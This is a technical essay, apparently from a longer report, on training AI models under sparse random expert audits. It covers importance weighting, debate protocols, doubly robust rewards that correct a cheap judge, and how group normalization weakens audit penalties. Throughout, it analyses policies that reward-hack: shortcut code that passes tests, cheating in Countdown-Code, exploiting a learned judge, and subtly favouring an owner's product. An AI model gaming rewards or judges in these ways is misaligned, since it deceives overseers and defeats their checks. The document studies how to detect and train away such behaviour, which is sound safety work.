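Suppose an agent makes 200 choices between two options, each at 50%, with a separate parameter for each choice. The run succeeds if and only if the third choice is right. With a baseline of 0.5, each verdict moves the third parameter by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 199 by 0.25 in a random direction. In the earlier model with a single parameter, noise multiplied the number of training steps by about $1 + 12/n$, where $n$ is the number of audits per step. Here the factor is $1 + 200/n$, and with 2,000 choices it would be $1 + 2{,}000/n$.

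At an audit rate of 5%, the weighting multiplies each of those random movements by 20 and raises the variance of one run's contribution from about 12 to about 250.

But the expert usually knows more than the number shows, and after two hours on a failed run can often say where it went wrong. If the expert reports that only the third choice mattered, the trainer can leave the other 199 parameters unchanged, and the factor drops to about $1 + 1/n$.

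Real work rarely allows such a clean answer, but part of the gain is available whenever a run fails at a definite point. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's data at turn 3 of 64. Nothing it does afterwards can have caused the failure, so the trainer can drop the penalty from the last 61 turns without changing the average gradient. (This is valid only if the run was really beyond saving. If a good agent could have recovered the data at turn 10, then turn 10 deserves some of the penalty.)

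In the toy example, the third choice settles the result. More often, later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models this by assuming that each step preserves only a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical signal about the steps before it. With $n$ runs and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, final results can then identify good and bad steps only up to about

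$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. One of Emadi's examples is a semiconductor factory with $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 tested wafers, which gives 47 steps. If the factory tested a random 1% of those wafers, the same formula would give 18. The model suits mistakes that later work can dilute or repair. It doesn't suit the deleted data, which are just as missing after 200 steps as after two.

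### Auditing random steps

An expert could instead judge randomly chosen steps, roughly as in one of Christiano's schemes on Arbital. The overseer there judges an answer by asking the system sub-questions. The procedure then picks one sub-question at random, and the overseer scores the system's answer to it in the same way.

Let $r_t$ be the expert's reward for step $t$, and suppose that the true reward is the sum of the step rewards. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the expert audits step $t$, which happens with a known probability $q_t$ above zero. Then

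$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{Z_t}{q_t}\, r_t\Big] = \sum_t r_t = R.$$

If 20 of a run's 200 steps are sloppy and each carries a one-point penalty, the true reward is −20. An expert who checks one random step finds a sloppy one 10% of the time. The penalty for that step is multiplied by 200, the number of steps, so the average estimate is 10% of −200, which equals the true reward of −20.

Step audits also help with credit assignment, because a verdict on step 50 concerns only that step and the ones that led up to it. They also let the trainer spread the expert's time by checking one step in each of 200 runs instead of all 200 steps in one run. This is usually more informative because steps in the same run tend to resemble each other, but the advantage shrinks if the expert has to read the first 49 steps to judge the fiftieth.

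All this depends on the true reward being a sum. Suppose instead that one of 200 steps contains a fatal error and the other 199 are fine. An expert who checks one random step misses the error 99.5% of the time, and would have to check 190 steps for a 95% chance of finding it.

The weighted average is still right for a run with one fatal error, since a 0.5% chance of a penalty of 200 averages 1. But a run with two fatal errors would average 2, even though it can fail only once. This can make training favour the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that makes exactly one fatal error in every run never succeeds. Another agent completes 90% of its runs perfectly and makes 20 fatal errors in each of the rest. It averages two errors per run, so it scores lower on step audits than the agent that always fails. In a milder example from Emadi, each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, so 99 steps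 are right on average, but only 37% of runs are right throughout.

No weighting can fix this. Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both are right, and the expert checks one at random. Whatever score the trainer assigns to each possible finding, the average score is the sum of a term that depends only on the first step and a term that depends only on the second. Correcting the first step therefore changes the average by the same amount whether or not the second step is right. But the true reward rises by 1 only if the second step is right, and otherwise stays the same. A similar argument rules out any scheme that always leaves at least one of 200 steps unchecked.

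*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that spot checks can still work for computations whose output stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments in them are wrong. If errors in up to 5% of the judgments can't change the result, a wrong result must involve errors in more than 5%, and 60 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. The full protocol also has to establish that the model put the right questions to the expert, which is harder when each question depends on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. They also cite a proof that no efficient method of checking a single model's work covers every computation, because some results depend on every judgment being right.

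Long legal documents, their example of work too expensive to check in full, can be fragile in this way. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

Some steps can't be judged in isolation. A command to delete a table may be correct if the agent made a backup 40 steps earlier and disastrous otherwise. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent tasks, unlike mathematics, the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. One can estimate it by restoring the exact situation before the action, trying a different action and comparing the results. Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased under suitable conditions, whereas the text of a run and its outcome may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or did harm. But every rerun needs its own verdict. That is fine when a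 program does the grading, but if an expert does it, the reruns multiply the expert work that sparse audits are meant to reduce.

### Evidence on step-level feedback

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of reward models trained on step labels and on final answers. The researchers had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a reward model on the labels. When this model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

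Those two reward models learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with a large reward model replacing the human labellers. Step labels did better at every amount of data. For each wrong solution, the labels stopped at the first mistake, so their whole advantage came from showing where that mistake was.

This supports asking an expert who fails an output to mark where it first went wrong. It is less direct evidence about training a policy, because Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models only on selecting among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning for later work. Their labellers also saw mostly wrong solutions that looked convincing, rather than a random sample. Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems and found similar final performance.

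*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) did train the policy, using GRPO on a half-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems. Rewarding the share of steps that matched a reference solution brought accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for rewarding the final answer. But that share is still one number for the whole answer, so the experiment shows the value of partial credit rather than of locating mistakes. In a closer look at 45 questions, 40% of solutions were logically well formed with the final-answer reward but only 22% with the step reward, the opposite of what is reported in the abstract. The step-rewarded model had learned to write long chains with many correct calculations that didn't always fit together.

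Theorists disagree about whether step labels are needed in principle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that verdicts on whole runs are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They assume that the true reward is a sum of step rewards and that the data cover the situations the trained policy will meet. They conclude that any gap in practice between the two kinds of label probably comes from the algorithms. Emadi replies that coverage gets exponentially worse as reasoning chains get longer, so the theorem doesn't help with long ones.

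Even where the theorem applies, a polynomial factor can mean a lot of expert time. In Jia and colleagues' bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs for the same guarantee. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller factor. It finds that step labels need about 6.7 times fewer examples for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100, provided that no step is redundant. A factor of 20 hardly matters when a program grades answers at almost no cost, but it matters a great deal when an expert spends ten minutes on each verdict. However, labelling 100 steps also takes longer than judging one result.

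Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where people usually agree on whether a step is right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether the benefits carry over to fields such as medicine and law. For audits, step-level feedback is probably safest as an addition to the overall verdict. The expert still decides whether the brief is good, and the marked mistake only helps the trainer decide where to apply the penalty.

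### Letting an opponent choose the step

A single fatal error in 200 steps is hard to find at random, but another model may be able to find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a contest between two models. Model A writes out its complete argument step by step. Model B either accepts it or names one step as wrong, and the expert checks only that step. A loses if the step is wrong, and B loses if it is right. A competent B finds the fatal error every time, whereas one random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it.

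The expert's verdict on the disputed step determines the verdict on the whole output, so it needs no weighting to account for the other 199 steps. The trainer can still choose at random which debates an expert judges and divide by the selection rate, as before.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge of a computation with about a million elementary operations has to read only 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation and three for its inputs and output. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the more realistic "doubly efficient" case, an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing and the judge needs far less.

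The method can also handle steps on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks A to review the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning, and A excludes a study as flawed. A also has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If B disputes the estimate, a group of raters looks at the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

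For this to work, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, A must be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and both models must predict human judgments accurately. The conclusion also mustn't be too sensitive to those judgments, because tiny shifts at many steps can add up to a different answer. The number of human judgments needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures this sensitivity, but not with the length of the argument. It may still be large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol samples roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, so this figure is a poor estimate of the number actually needed.

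Writing everything out is a lot of work for A too. A coding model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. A less demanding kind of debate lets the models focus on one claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value, then that one library call in it doesn't behave as the coding model said. In the end, the expert only has to check which version of the library the company uses.

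The weakness is that A can split an easy question into claims so hard that B knows something is wrong but can't find it. In the 2025 protocol, B instead assigns a probability to each claim, and A has to show that some probability is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, A loses. This protects against hidden errors but also rejects correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which a revised definition of stability has since fixed.)

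Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability and a reason for one of them to be truthful. The second condition holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true for claims about library versions but not for subtle judgments about a contract. A trainer using audits can partly measure this by having experts fully review some debated outputs and counting the errors that B missed.

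### When the verdict comes late

Careful audits take time, and the policy keeps changing while the expert works. DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run updated the policy about every 69 seconds. A verdict that took a day would have arrived about 1,260 updates after the model produced the output.

The trainer can correct for this with an *importance ratio*, the probability of the output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

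$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Averaging over the old policy's outputs multiplies each one by $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves the average over the new policy. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of weight to correct for sampling from an altered model.

Recall the coding model that used the honest method for 20% of its outputs, where experts audited 5% and each audited success counted as 20. If the model uses the honest method 40% of the time by the time the verdicts arrive, honest outputs have a ratio of 2 and shortcut outputs a ratio of 0.75. In the batch of 1,000, the six audited honest successes now count as 40 each and the eight shortcut successes as 15 each. The average push is

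$$\frac{6 \times 40 \times 0.6 - 8 \times 15 \times 0.4}{1000} = 0.096,$$

which is the current policy gradient. Without the ratios it would be 0.008, and if the honest method had reached 50%, the uncorrected push would favour the shortcut. (Subtracting the old average reward first restores the right direction in this example, but not the right size.)

The ratio adds noise, especially for long outputs, because an output's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token was an even choice between two options and the new policy has shifted the probabilities to 51% and 49%. Each token's ratio is then 1.02 or 0.98, and the average squared ratio for an output of $T$ tokens is $1.0004^T$. That is about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and about 55 for 10,000, at which point 50 late audits are worth roughly as much as one done promptly. For an agent's run of 100,000 tokens, the correction is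 useless. This noise also multiplies the noise from dividing by the audit rate.

Trainers usually compromise. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a training rule that computes a separate ratio for each token and limits the ratio's effect when it moves too far from 1. This reduces the noise, but the average is no longer exactly right, partly because a token's ratio doesn't account for how likely the new policy is to reach that point in the text. Jia and colleagues observe that ratios for single steps can be exponentially smaller than those for whole runs, which is another reason to prefer step-level verdicts when experts are slow.

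A trainer can avoid the problem by waiting for the verdicts before each update. If each wait lasted a day, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 28 years, but 50 large updates would take less than two months. A few updates with many audits each are therefore more practical when experts are slow.

### Harm spread over several outputs

Some failures result from several outputs combined. A coding agent might introduce a vulnerability through five separate changes, each of which a careful reviewer would approve. At an audit rate of 1%, the chance that experts audit all five is one in ten billion. Even auditing every change would not help much if reviewers judged each one alone.

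The trainer can instead draw whole projects at random and have an expert judge all the changes in each project together. The expert can then see the vulnerability and catch more kinds of harm, but each audit takes longer, so the trainer gets fewer of them. Credit assignment also gets worse, because one verdict has to cover many more tokens. It might be sensible to judge most outputs singly and a few projects as a whole, as long as the trainer knows the probability of each kind of audit.

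A slight bias can also add up to harm. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends its owner's product in 55% of cases where two products are equally good. Each recommendation is defensible, so every audit passes. But in 1,000 audited cases of this kind, the assistant would recommend the owner's product about 550 times, roughly three standard errors above an even split, and a company that keeps a tally would notice. To train the bias away, the company would need a reward based on the overall pattern, because no single recommendation deserves a penalty.

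## Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert checks

A cheap judge scores every output, including the 95% or 99% that no expert audits. A trainer who uses only weighted audits ignores those scores. If the trainer could remove the accepted errors from them, every output would supply a useful signal at almost no cost. Moya and colleagues prove three results showing that, in general, analysing the scores more cleverly cannot remove these errors without experts.

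### Why the judge's record is not enough

Suppose the automatic tests pass 860 of the coding model's 1,000 outputs, but an expert would pass only 280 of those 860. The training record contains the prompts, the outputs, the test results and anything a program can compute from them, including the policy's probabilities and gradients. Moya and colleagues consider every way of labelling the outputs right or wrong that is consistent with this record. They assume the tests never fail correct work, so the 140 rejected outputs must be wrong. Any combination of the 860 accepted outputs could be right, because the test results and the training would have been the same in every case.

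This makes it impossible to detect accepted errors from the record. If a monitor that reads the record raises an alarm 80% of the time when some accepted outputs are wrong, it also raises one 80% of the time when all 860 are right.

Knowing that errors exist doesn't help the monitor identify them. If we swap the labels, the 580 errors become correct and the 280 correct outputs become errors. Both labellings contain errors and both fit the record. Any label the monitor gives an output is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its error probabilities under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so it does no better than a coin flip under at least one of them.

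A trainer doesn't have to identify every error to make errors rarer, but the swap shows that the record isn't enough for this either. Under the true labels, the update must make the 580 outputs less likely without making the 280 less likely, and under the swapped labels it must do the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing an update from it chooses the same update, which must fail in at least one case.

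The result also applies when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, which is a common safeguard. The penalty limits decreases in the probability of errors as much as increases. If the original model answered correctly half the time and training has raised that to 80%, the penalty does harm by pulling the policy back toward 50%.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, but in practice people know more than the record contains. Anyone who knows that a list of trains is not a rule can spot the shortcut that Helff and colleagues found. That knowledge excludes most of the labellings, including those the proof relies on. An audit also excludes labellings, but only those that disagree with the expert about one output, which leaves 859 accepted outputs undecided. To generalize from a few verdicts to the other outputs, the trainer must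 either assume which outputs are alike or choose the audited outputs at random.

### The doubly robust reward

The formula that corrected the test scores earlier works with any cheap judge. Let $f$ be the judge's score for an output. The doubly robust reward is

$$f + \frac{Z}{p}(R - f).$$

An unaudited output receives the judge's score as its reward. As long as the judge gives its score before the audit, only $Z$ is random for a given output, and $Z/p$ averages 1. The average reward is therefore $f + (R - f) = R$, even if the judge is biased, error-prone or open to manipulation.

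With pass-or-fail tests that never reject correct work, $R - f$ is −1 for an accepted error and 0 for everything else. The average update is then the gradient that makes passing more likely, minus the gradient that makes accepted errors more likely. In projected audit correction, Moya and colleagues adjust the audit-based estimate of the second gradient so that subtracting it doesn't slow the rise in accepted outputs.

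The reward is called doubly robust because a good judge also gives some protection against a wrong audit rate. Suppose that experts really audit an output with probability $p^*$, while the trainer divides by $p$. The average reward becomes

$$f + \frac{p^*}{p}(R - f) = R + \Big(\frac{p^*}{p} - 1\Big)(R - f).$$

The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If experts would disagree about an output, $R$ varies with the expert, and the judge only has to match their average. For example, the judge should score an output 0.7 if 70% of experts would pass it.

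In the earlier example, experts abandoned three-quarters of their audits of honest outputs, so plain weighting made the shortcut look better. If we add a judge that passes 65% of the honest outputs, including everything the expert would pass, the honest method's average reward is $0.65 + 0.25 \times (0.6 - 0.65) = 0.6375$. This is only slightly above the correct value of 0.6, and training still favours the honest method.

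This protection is complete only if the judge is right about each output. A judge that gives every output 0.28 is right on average, but with the abandoned audits it would put the honest method at 0.36. The protection also fails if experts abandon an audit because of what they have found, since the finished audits are then a biased sample of the judge's mistakes. In a well-run scheme the trainer sets the audit rate and knows it, so tolerance for a bad judge matters more than tolerance for a bad rate.

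The idea comes from statistics. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) studied regressions where some explanatory variables were measured for only part of the sample. They weighted the complete cases by the inverse of their probability of being complete, and added a term that also uses the incomplete cases. Dudík, Langford and Li brought the method to machine learning in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). Their problem resembles one faced by a website that shows each visitor one article and records whether they click, but can't observe whether they would have clicked on a different one. A model predicts the missing clicks, and the recorded clicks, weighted by inverse probability, are used to correct the predictions. With expert audits, the missing values are the experts' verdicts on unaudited outputs.

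### How a good judge cuts the noise

For a given output, the random factor $Z/p$ has variance $(1-p)/p$, and the reward multiplies it by $R - f$. The draw therefore adds a variance of $(R-f)^2(1-p)/p$ to a reward whose average is $R$. Averaging this over all outputs, and adding the variation in $R$ itself, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-f)^2\big].$$

Without a judge, $f$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a weighted reward. Adding a judge makes the noise from the draw depend on how often the judge is wrong instead of on how large the rewards are.

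For the honest method in the running example, the variance without a judge was $0.24 + 19 \times 0.6 = 11.64$. If a judge gives pass-or-fail scores that disagree with the expert on 5% of the honest outputs, the variance is

$$0.24 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.19,$$

which is about a tenth as large. A baseline is the special case of a judge that gives every output the same score. The best constant for the honest method, 0.6, brought the variance down only to 4.8.

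Without a judge, it takes about 4,800 audits of each method to distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 58%. With a judge that is wrong about 5% of each method's outputs, it takes about 1,200 audits of each at the same audit rate. This reduces the total expert time from 1,600 hours to 400.

A judge also makes it worthwhile to generate more outputs. With one, the average over $N$ outputs and $n$ audits has a variance of about

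$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-f)^2]}{n}$$

at low audit rates. The judge scores all $N$ outputs, so extra outputs shrink the first term, and the experts only have to measure the judge's mistakes. If those are rare, a few audits go a long way.

The judge also reduces noise in the policy gradient. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, a judge that misjudges 5% of them reduces the standard error of the push toward the honest method from 0.031 to 0.014, which makes a push in the wrong direction extremely unlikely.

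### When the policy exploits the judge

Suppose the policy then learns to write honest-looking code that the judge overrates, until judge and expert disagree on 40% of the honest outputs. The expert still passes 60%, so the average reward is still right, but the variance rises to

$$0.24 + 19 \times 0.4 = 7.84.$$

This is much worse than the 4.8 from a constant score. A judge that passed everything would disagree with the expert just as often.

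The policy can learn to exploit the judge even when the reward is correct on average. Errors that the judge accepts average the correct reward of 0 only because each audited one receives −19. When errors make up only 1% of outputs, about 60% of batches with 50 audits contain no audited error, and training on those batches reinforces the errors. The occasional −19 offsets this only if the training software applies it in full. A judge can also become less accurate without any exploitation, because the policy has moved to kinds of work that the judge never scored well.

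One benefit of growing disagreement is that audits find the errors more often. As accepted errors rise from 5% to 40% of outputs, the training signal against them grows about fivefold while the noise grows a little less than threefold, so the errors become easier to train away. The extra noise mainly makes it harder for the model to learn other things, such as the difference between adequate code and slightly better code.

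The trainer can watch for this without extra audits, since the random audits also measure how often the judge is wrong. Fifty audits turn up two or three disagreements on average if the judge is wrong 5% of the time, and about 20 if it is wrong 40% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take several hundred audits.

A trainer who notices that the judge has become unreliable can give its scores less weight. In the batch where the tests pass 860 outputs and the expert would pass 280, every choice of $f$ below gives the same average reward:

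| Score $f$ for each output | Average of $(R-f)^2$ | Variance at 5% audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every output (no judge) | 0.28 | 5.5 |
| 0.28 for every output | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail | 0.58 | 11.2 |
| 0.33 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.86 for honest passes, 0.22 for shortcut passes, 0 for failures | 0.14 | 2.9 |

Using the raw test score is twice as noisy as using no judge. The extra noise can be removed by lowering the score of a pass to the share of passes that experts confirm. If 43 of 50 outputs audited earlier had passed the tests, and experts confirmed 14 of those 43, that share is 0.33. Even then, the tests are barely better than a constant, because a test that most outputs pass does little to distinguish between them. The last row requires a judge that can recognize the shortcut. A judge would need to recognize much more than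 the shortcut to get down to the 1.19 of the earlier example, which is a reason to keep retraining it.

### Correcting the reward or retraining the judge

A trainer can also use the expert verdicts to train a better judge and use its scores as the whole reward, instead of correcting the reward. This avoids the factor of $1/p$, so the signal has much less noise. But training then rewards any errors the new judge still accepts, at least until the next retraining.

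A judge that passes 65% of the honest outputs when the expert would pass 60% overestimates the honest method's reward by 0.05, however many outputs it scores. With 200 outputs and ten audits, the doubly robust estimate is typically off by 0.077, so the judge alone is more accurate. With 1,000 outputs and 50 audits, the doubly robust estimate is more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.035. The two are about equally accurate at roughly 20 audits. Averaged over 100 batches of 200 outputs, the doubly robust estimate's typical error falls to 0.008, while the judge's error is still 0.05.

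The judge's error won't stay at 0.05 during training, because each update makes the overrated outputs more common. This favours the correction in long runs. Retraining may be better in a short run with few audits, or with a judge that the policy can't easily exploit.

Retraining the judge and correcting its scores work well together. The trainer can retrain the judge on all past audits, use it to score the next batch, and correct those scores with that batch's audits. Retraining reduces the judge's disagreement with the experts, and therefore the noise in the corrected scores, and the correction removes the remaining bias.

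The order of these steps matters because the corrections can vanish if the trainer retrains the judge on a batch's audits before computing $R - f$ for that batch. A judge that has memorized the 50 audited outputs matches the expert's verdicts on all of them, so every correction is zero. If its scores for the other outputs haven't changed, the effect is the same as replacing the test score with the expert's verdict on only the audited outputs, which earlier left the shortcut with an average reward of 0.865. The trainer can avoid this by scoring each batch with the judge as it was before training on that batch's audits, or by splitting the audits in half, training a separate judge on each half and using each judge to score the other half.

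### An experiment with retrained judges

Ye and Benton (2026) ran the fullest test of retraining in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which addresses the limit on expert time that Shlegeris described. A strong language model stood in for the expert and gave each output a written review and a score. The cheap judge was a copy of the policy model, which was weaker than the expert model.

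Ye and Benton used two tasks that have no checkable answer. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and by 18 points for the plans. This took on the order of 100,000 expert scores. They report every other method's result as a share of that improvement.

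Training on the weak judge without retraining it achieved 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for plans. Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall. Without those checks, the judge's scores would have kept rising while the expert's fell.

The first attempt to improve the judge changed its instructions. In the main version, the expert model wrote a grading rubric based on ten reviewed outputs. The policy trained on the judge's scores until the expert's scores dropped, and then the expert reviewed new outputs and wrote a new rubric. This achieved about 35% of the improvement on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert reviews than full expert scoring for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. For plans, then, it did no better than the original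 judge. Rubrics after the first revision added little, and most of the reviews were used to check for exploitation and choose between rubrics.

Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's reviews worked much better:

| Task | Reviews before training | Further reviews | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 every 800 steps | all |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 every 500 steps | about 80% |
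| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 every 500 steps | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 every 250 steps | all |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 every 250 steps | all |

The story runs reached the full improvement with a third as many reviews as full expert scoring, and 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. The plan runs reached the full improvement with a tenth as many. The paper's ratios imply that full scoring of the stories took about 150,000 reviews, so a twentieth is roughly 7,500. At ten minutes each, those would take 1,250 hours of human work, which is expensive but possible.

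The written reviews were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a judge on the same number of stories with only the expert's numerical scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every retraining. A judge trained on the reviews without the scores did as well as one trained on both. Reviews probably help because they give reasons that apply to other stories, whereas a judge that sees only scores can match them using superficial features. For a company that already pays for expert audits, adding reviews costs little, since an expert who has spent an hour on a brief can write down the reasons in a few more minutes.

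In the experiment, the correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores for the same prompt fell as training went on, and it fell faster with judges that were easier to exploit. Even a judge revised with the rubrics and examples generally agreed with the expert less than the original judge had at the start of training. The researchers kept checking because once a policy had learned to exploit its judge, the behavior was hard to undo. They needed about 1,000 expert scores to measure the correlation cleanly.

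Randomly choosing which outputs to include as examples in the judge's instructions worked as well as choosing the ones the judge scored least consistently or got most wrong. This is mildly encouraging for random audits, but it was a weak test of selection because the instructions had room for only five or ten examples.

Ye and Benton also explain why an inaccurate judge can be useful. If training raises each output's probability in proportion to the judge's advantage for it, the expert's average score changes in proportion to the average product of the judge's and the expert's advantages. Any positive correlation between the two should then improve the expert's score somewhat. In practice, the score sometimes fell despite a positive correlation. This can happen because outputs share parameters, so training can't adjust each one independently.

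The doubly robust reward needs a much better judge. If the judge's scores correlate with the expert's at $\rho$, and the trainer rescales them as well as possible, the average of $(R - f)^2$ is $(1 - \rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Compared with a constant score, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the noise from the draw, while a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. So a mediocre judge may be good enough to start improving a policy but save few audits when the trainer wants the right average.

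The expert and the judge were both language models, so these results are less certain for human experts. For the plans, both models came from the same company, and shared habits may have made it easier for one to imitate the other. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and note that runs with the same data could differ considerably.

### Tests of the corrected reward

That experiment doesn't test the doubly robust reward, because the expert's verdicts affected the policy only through the judge. Li and colleagues come closer to testing it, since the divided penalty that brought cheating below 1% in their three Countdown-Code runs is the doubly robust reward with the basic test as the judge.

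Those runs scored a cheat (−0.8) lower than an honest failure (0.2). In a single run that scored the two equally, 14.7% of outputs in the last ten steps were still cheats. An unbiased reward equals the expert's score on average, so if the expert scores cheats and honest failures equally, the average update doesn't favour either in a group that contains only those two.

The heavier penalty also makes the signal noisier. A cheat's test reward is 1.2, so the correction is −2 with the penalty and −1 without it, and the variance of the noise grows with the square of the correction. At the start of training, the draw added a variance of about 2.6 with the penalty and 0.65 without it. This variance is also proportional to the share of cheats, so it nearly disappears if the correction eliminates cheating, but grows if the correction fails and cheating spreads.

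Noise seems to have made these models less accurate. Li and colleagues also trained models with a biased but less noisy scheme, using about the same number of audits, and those models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points more of the held-out problems. Some of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit, but a gap remained among finished answers.

Li and colleagues also describe a blog post in which Sakib and colleagues calculated how noisy several unbiased corrections would be for coding agents. One of these corrections applies to normalized advantages instead of rewards. The calculations used stored attempts at software tasks, so they don't measure how training with each correction would change a model.

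Li and colleagues used a fixed test as the judge and, as the expert, a program that needed little enough compute to run on every output. Ye and Benton used a judge that learned, but they never corrected its scores with weighted audits. So neither experiment tests the combination that looks best in theory, which is to retrain a language-model judge on past audits and correct its scores with new ones. A direct test could use the short-story task, keep the number of expert reviews fixed, and compare a retrained judge with and without the correction. Based on the arithmetic, the correction would probably add noise early on, when the judge is newly trained and the policy hasn't yet found its weaknesses, and be most useful in the last few hundred steps before each retraining.

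## What standard training procedures do to a rescaled reward

All of these corrections rely on rare, large numbers. In the running example, a shortcut output that passes the tests and then fails an audit gets a reward of −19. This has the right effect only if it moves the parameters 19 times as far as a reward of −1. Most training software interferes with this because it limits or rescales extreme values to keep them from ruining a run.

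At an audit rate of 5%, an accepted error with a true reward of 0 receives a reward of 1 in 95% of draws and −19 in the other 5%, which averages $0.95 - 0.95 = 0$. If a training procedure kept only the sign of each reward, the average would be $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and training would reinforce the error almost as strongly as it would without audits. Standard procedures discard less of the reward's magnitude, but some come close to keeping only the sign.

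### Group normalization

Li and colleagues showed that, without group normalization, an audit scheme affects the average gradient only through the product of the audit probability and the correction. The advantage in this case is *centred*, meaning that it is the reward minus the group's average, with no division. Because this only adds and subtracts rewards, the average advantage depends only on the outputs' average rewards.

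Dividing by the group's standard deviation invalidates the result because the standard deviation also depends on which outputs the experts audit. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) points out the same problem in a scheme that saves computation by finishing only some of a model's partly written answers, then weights those by inverse probability. The numerator and denominator depend on the same rewards, so the average of the ratio generally doesn't equal the ratio of the averages.

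Recall the group of eight answers in Countdown-Code, with four cheats that earn 1.2 and four honest failures that earn 0.2. Experts audit each cheat with probability 0.28, and a caught cheat gets −5.94. To measure the push on cheating, Li and colleagues add up the cheats' advantages and divide by the size of the group. A positive value means that training reinforces the cheats. Working through each possible number of caught cheats gives:

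| Cheats caught | Chance | Push with normalization | Push with centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.468 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.083 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.536 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.250 |

A full audit, which gives every cheat −0.8, produces a push of −0.468 with normalization and −0.250 without it. Centring alone therefore reproduces the full audit's push on average. With random audits, normalization turns a strong push against cheating into a very slight push in its favour. No audits would be worse, at +0.468, but the penalty was meant to have a much larger effect.

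With centring, each additional caught cheat lowers the push by 0.446. With normalization, the first lowers it by 0.55 and each of the others by only 0.12 to 0.14, because the large penalties also inflate the standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that a normalized advantage in a group of $K$ outputs cannot fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is −2.47 for a group of eight. As the penalty on a single output grows without limit, that output's advantage approaches this bound, and every other output's advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.35. A caught cheat at −5.94 already has an advantage of −2.42, so a penalty a hundred times larger would barely change the advantages.

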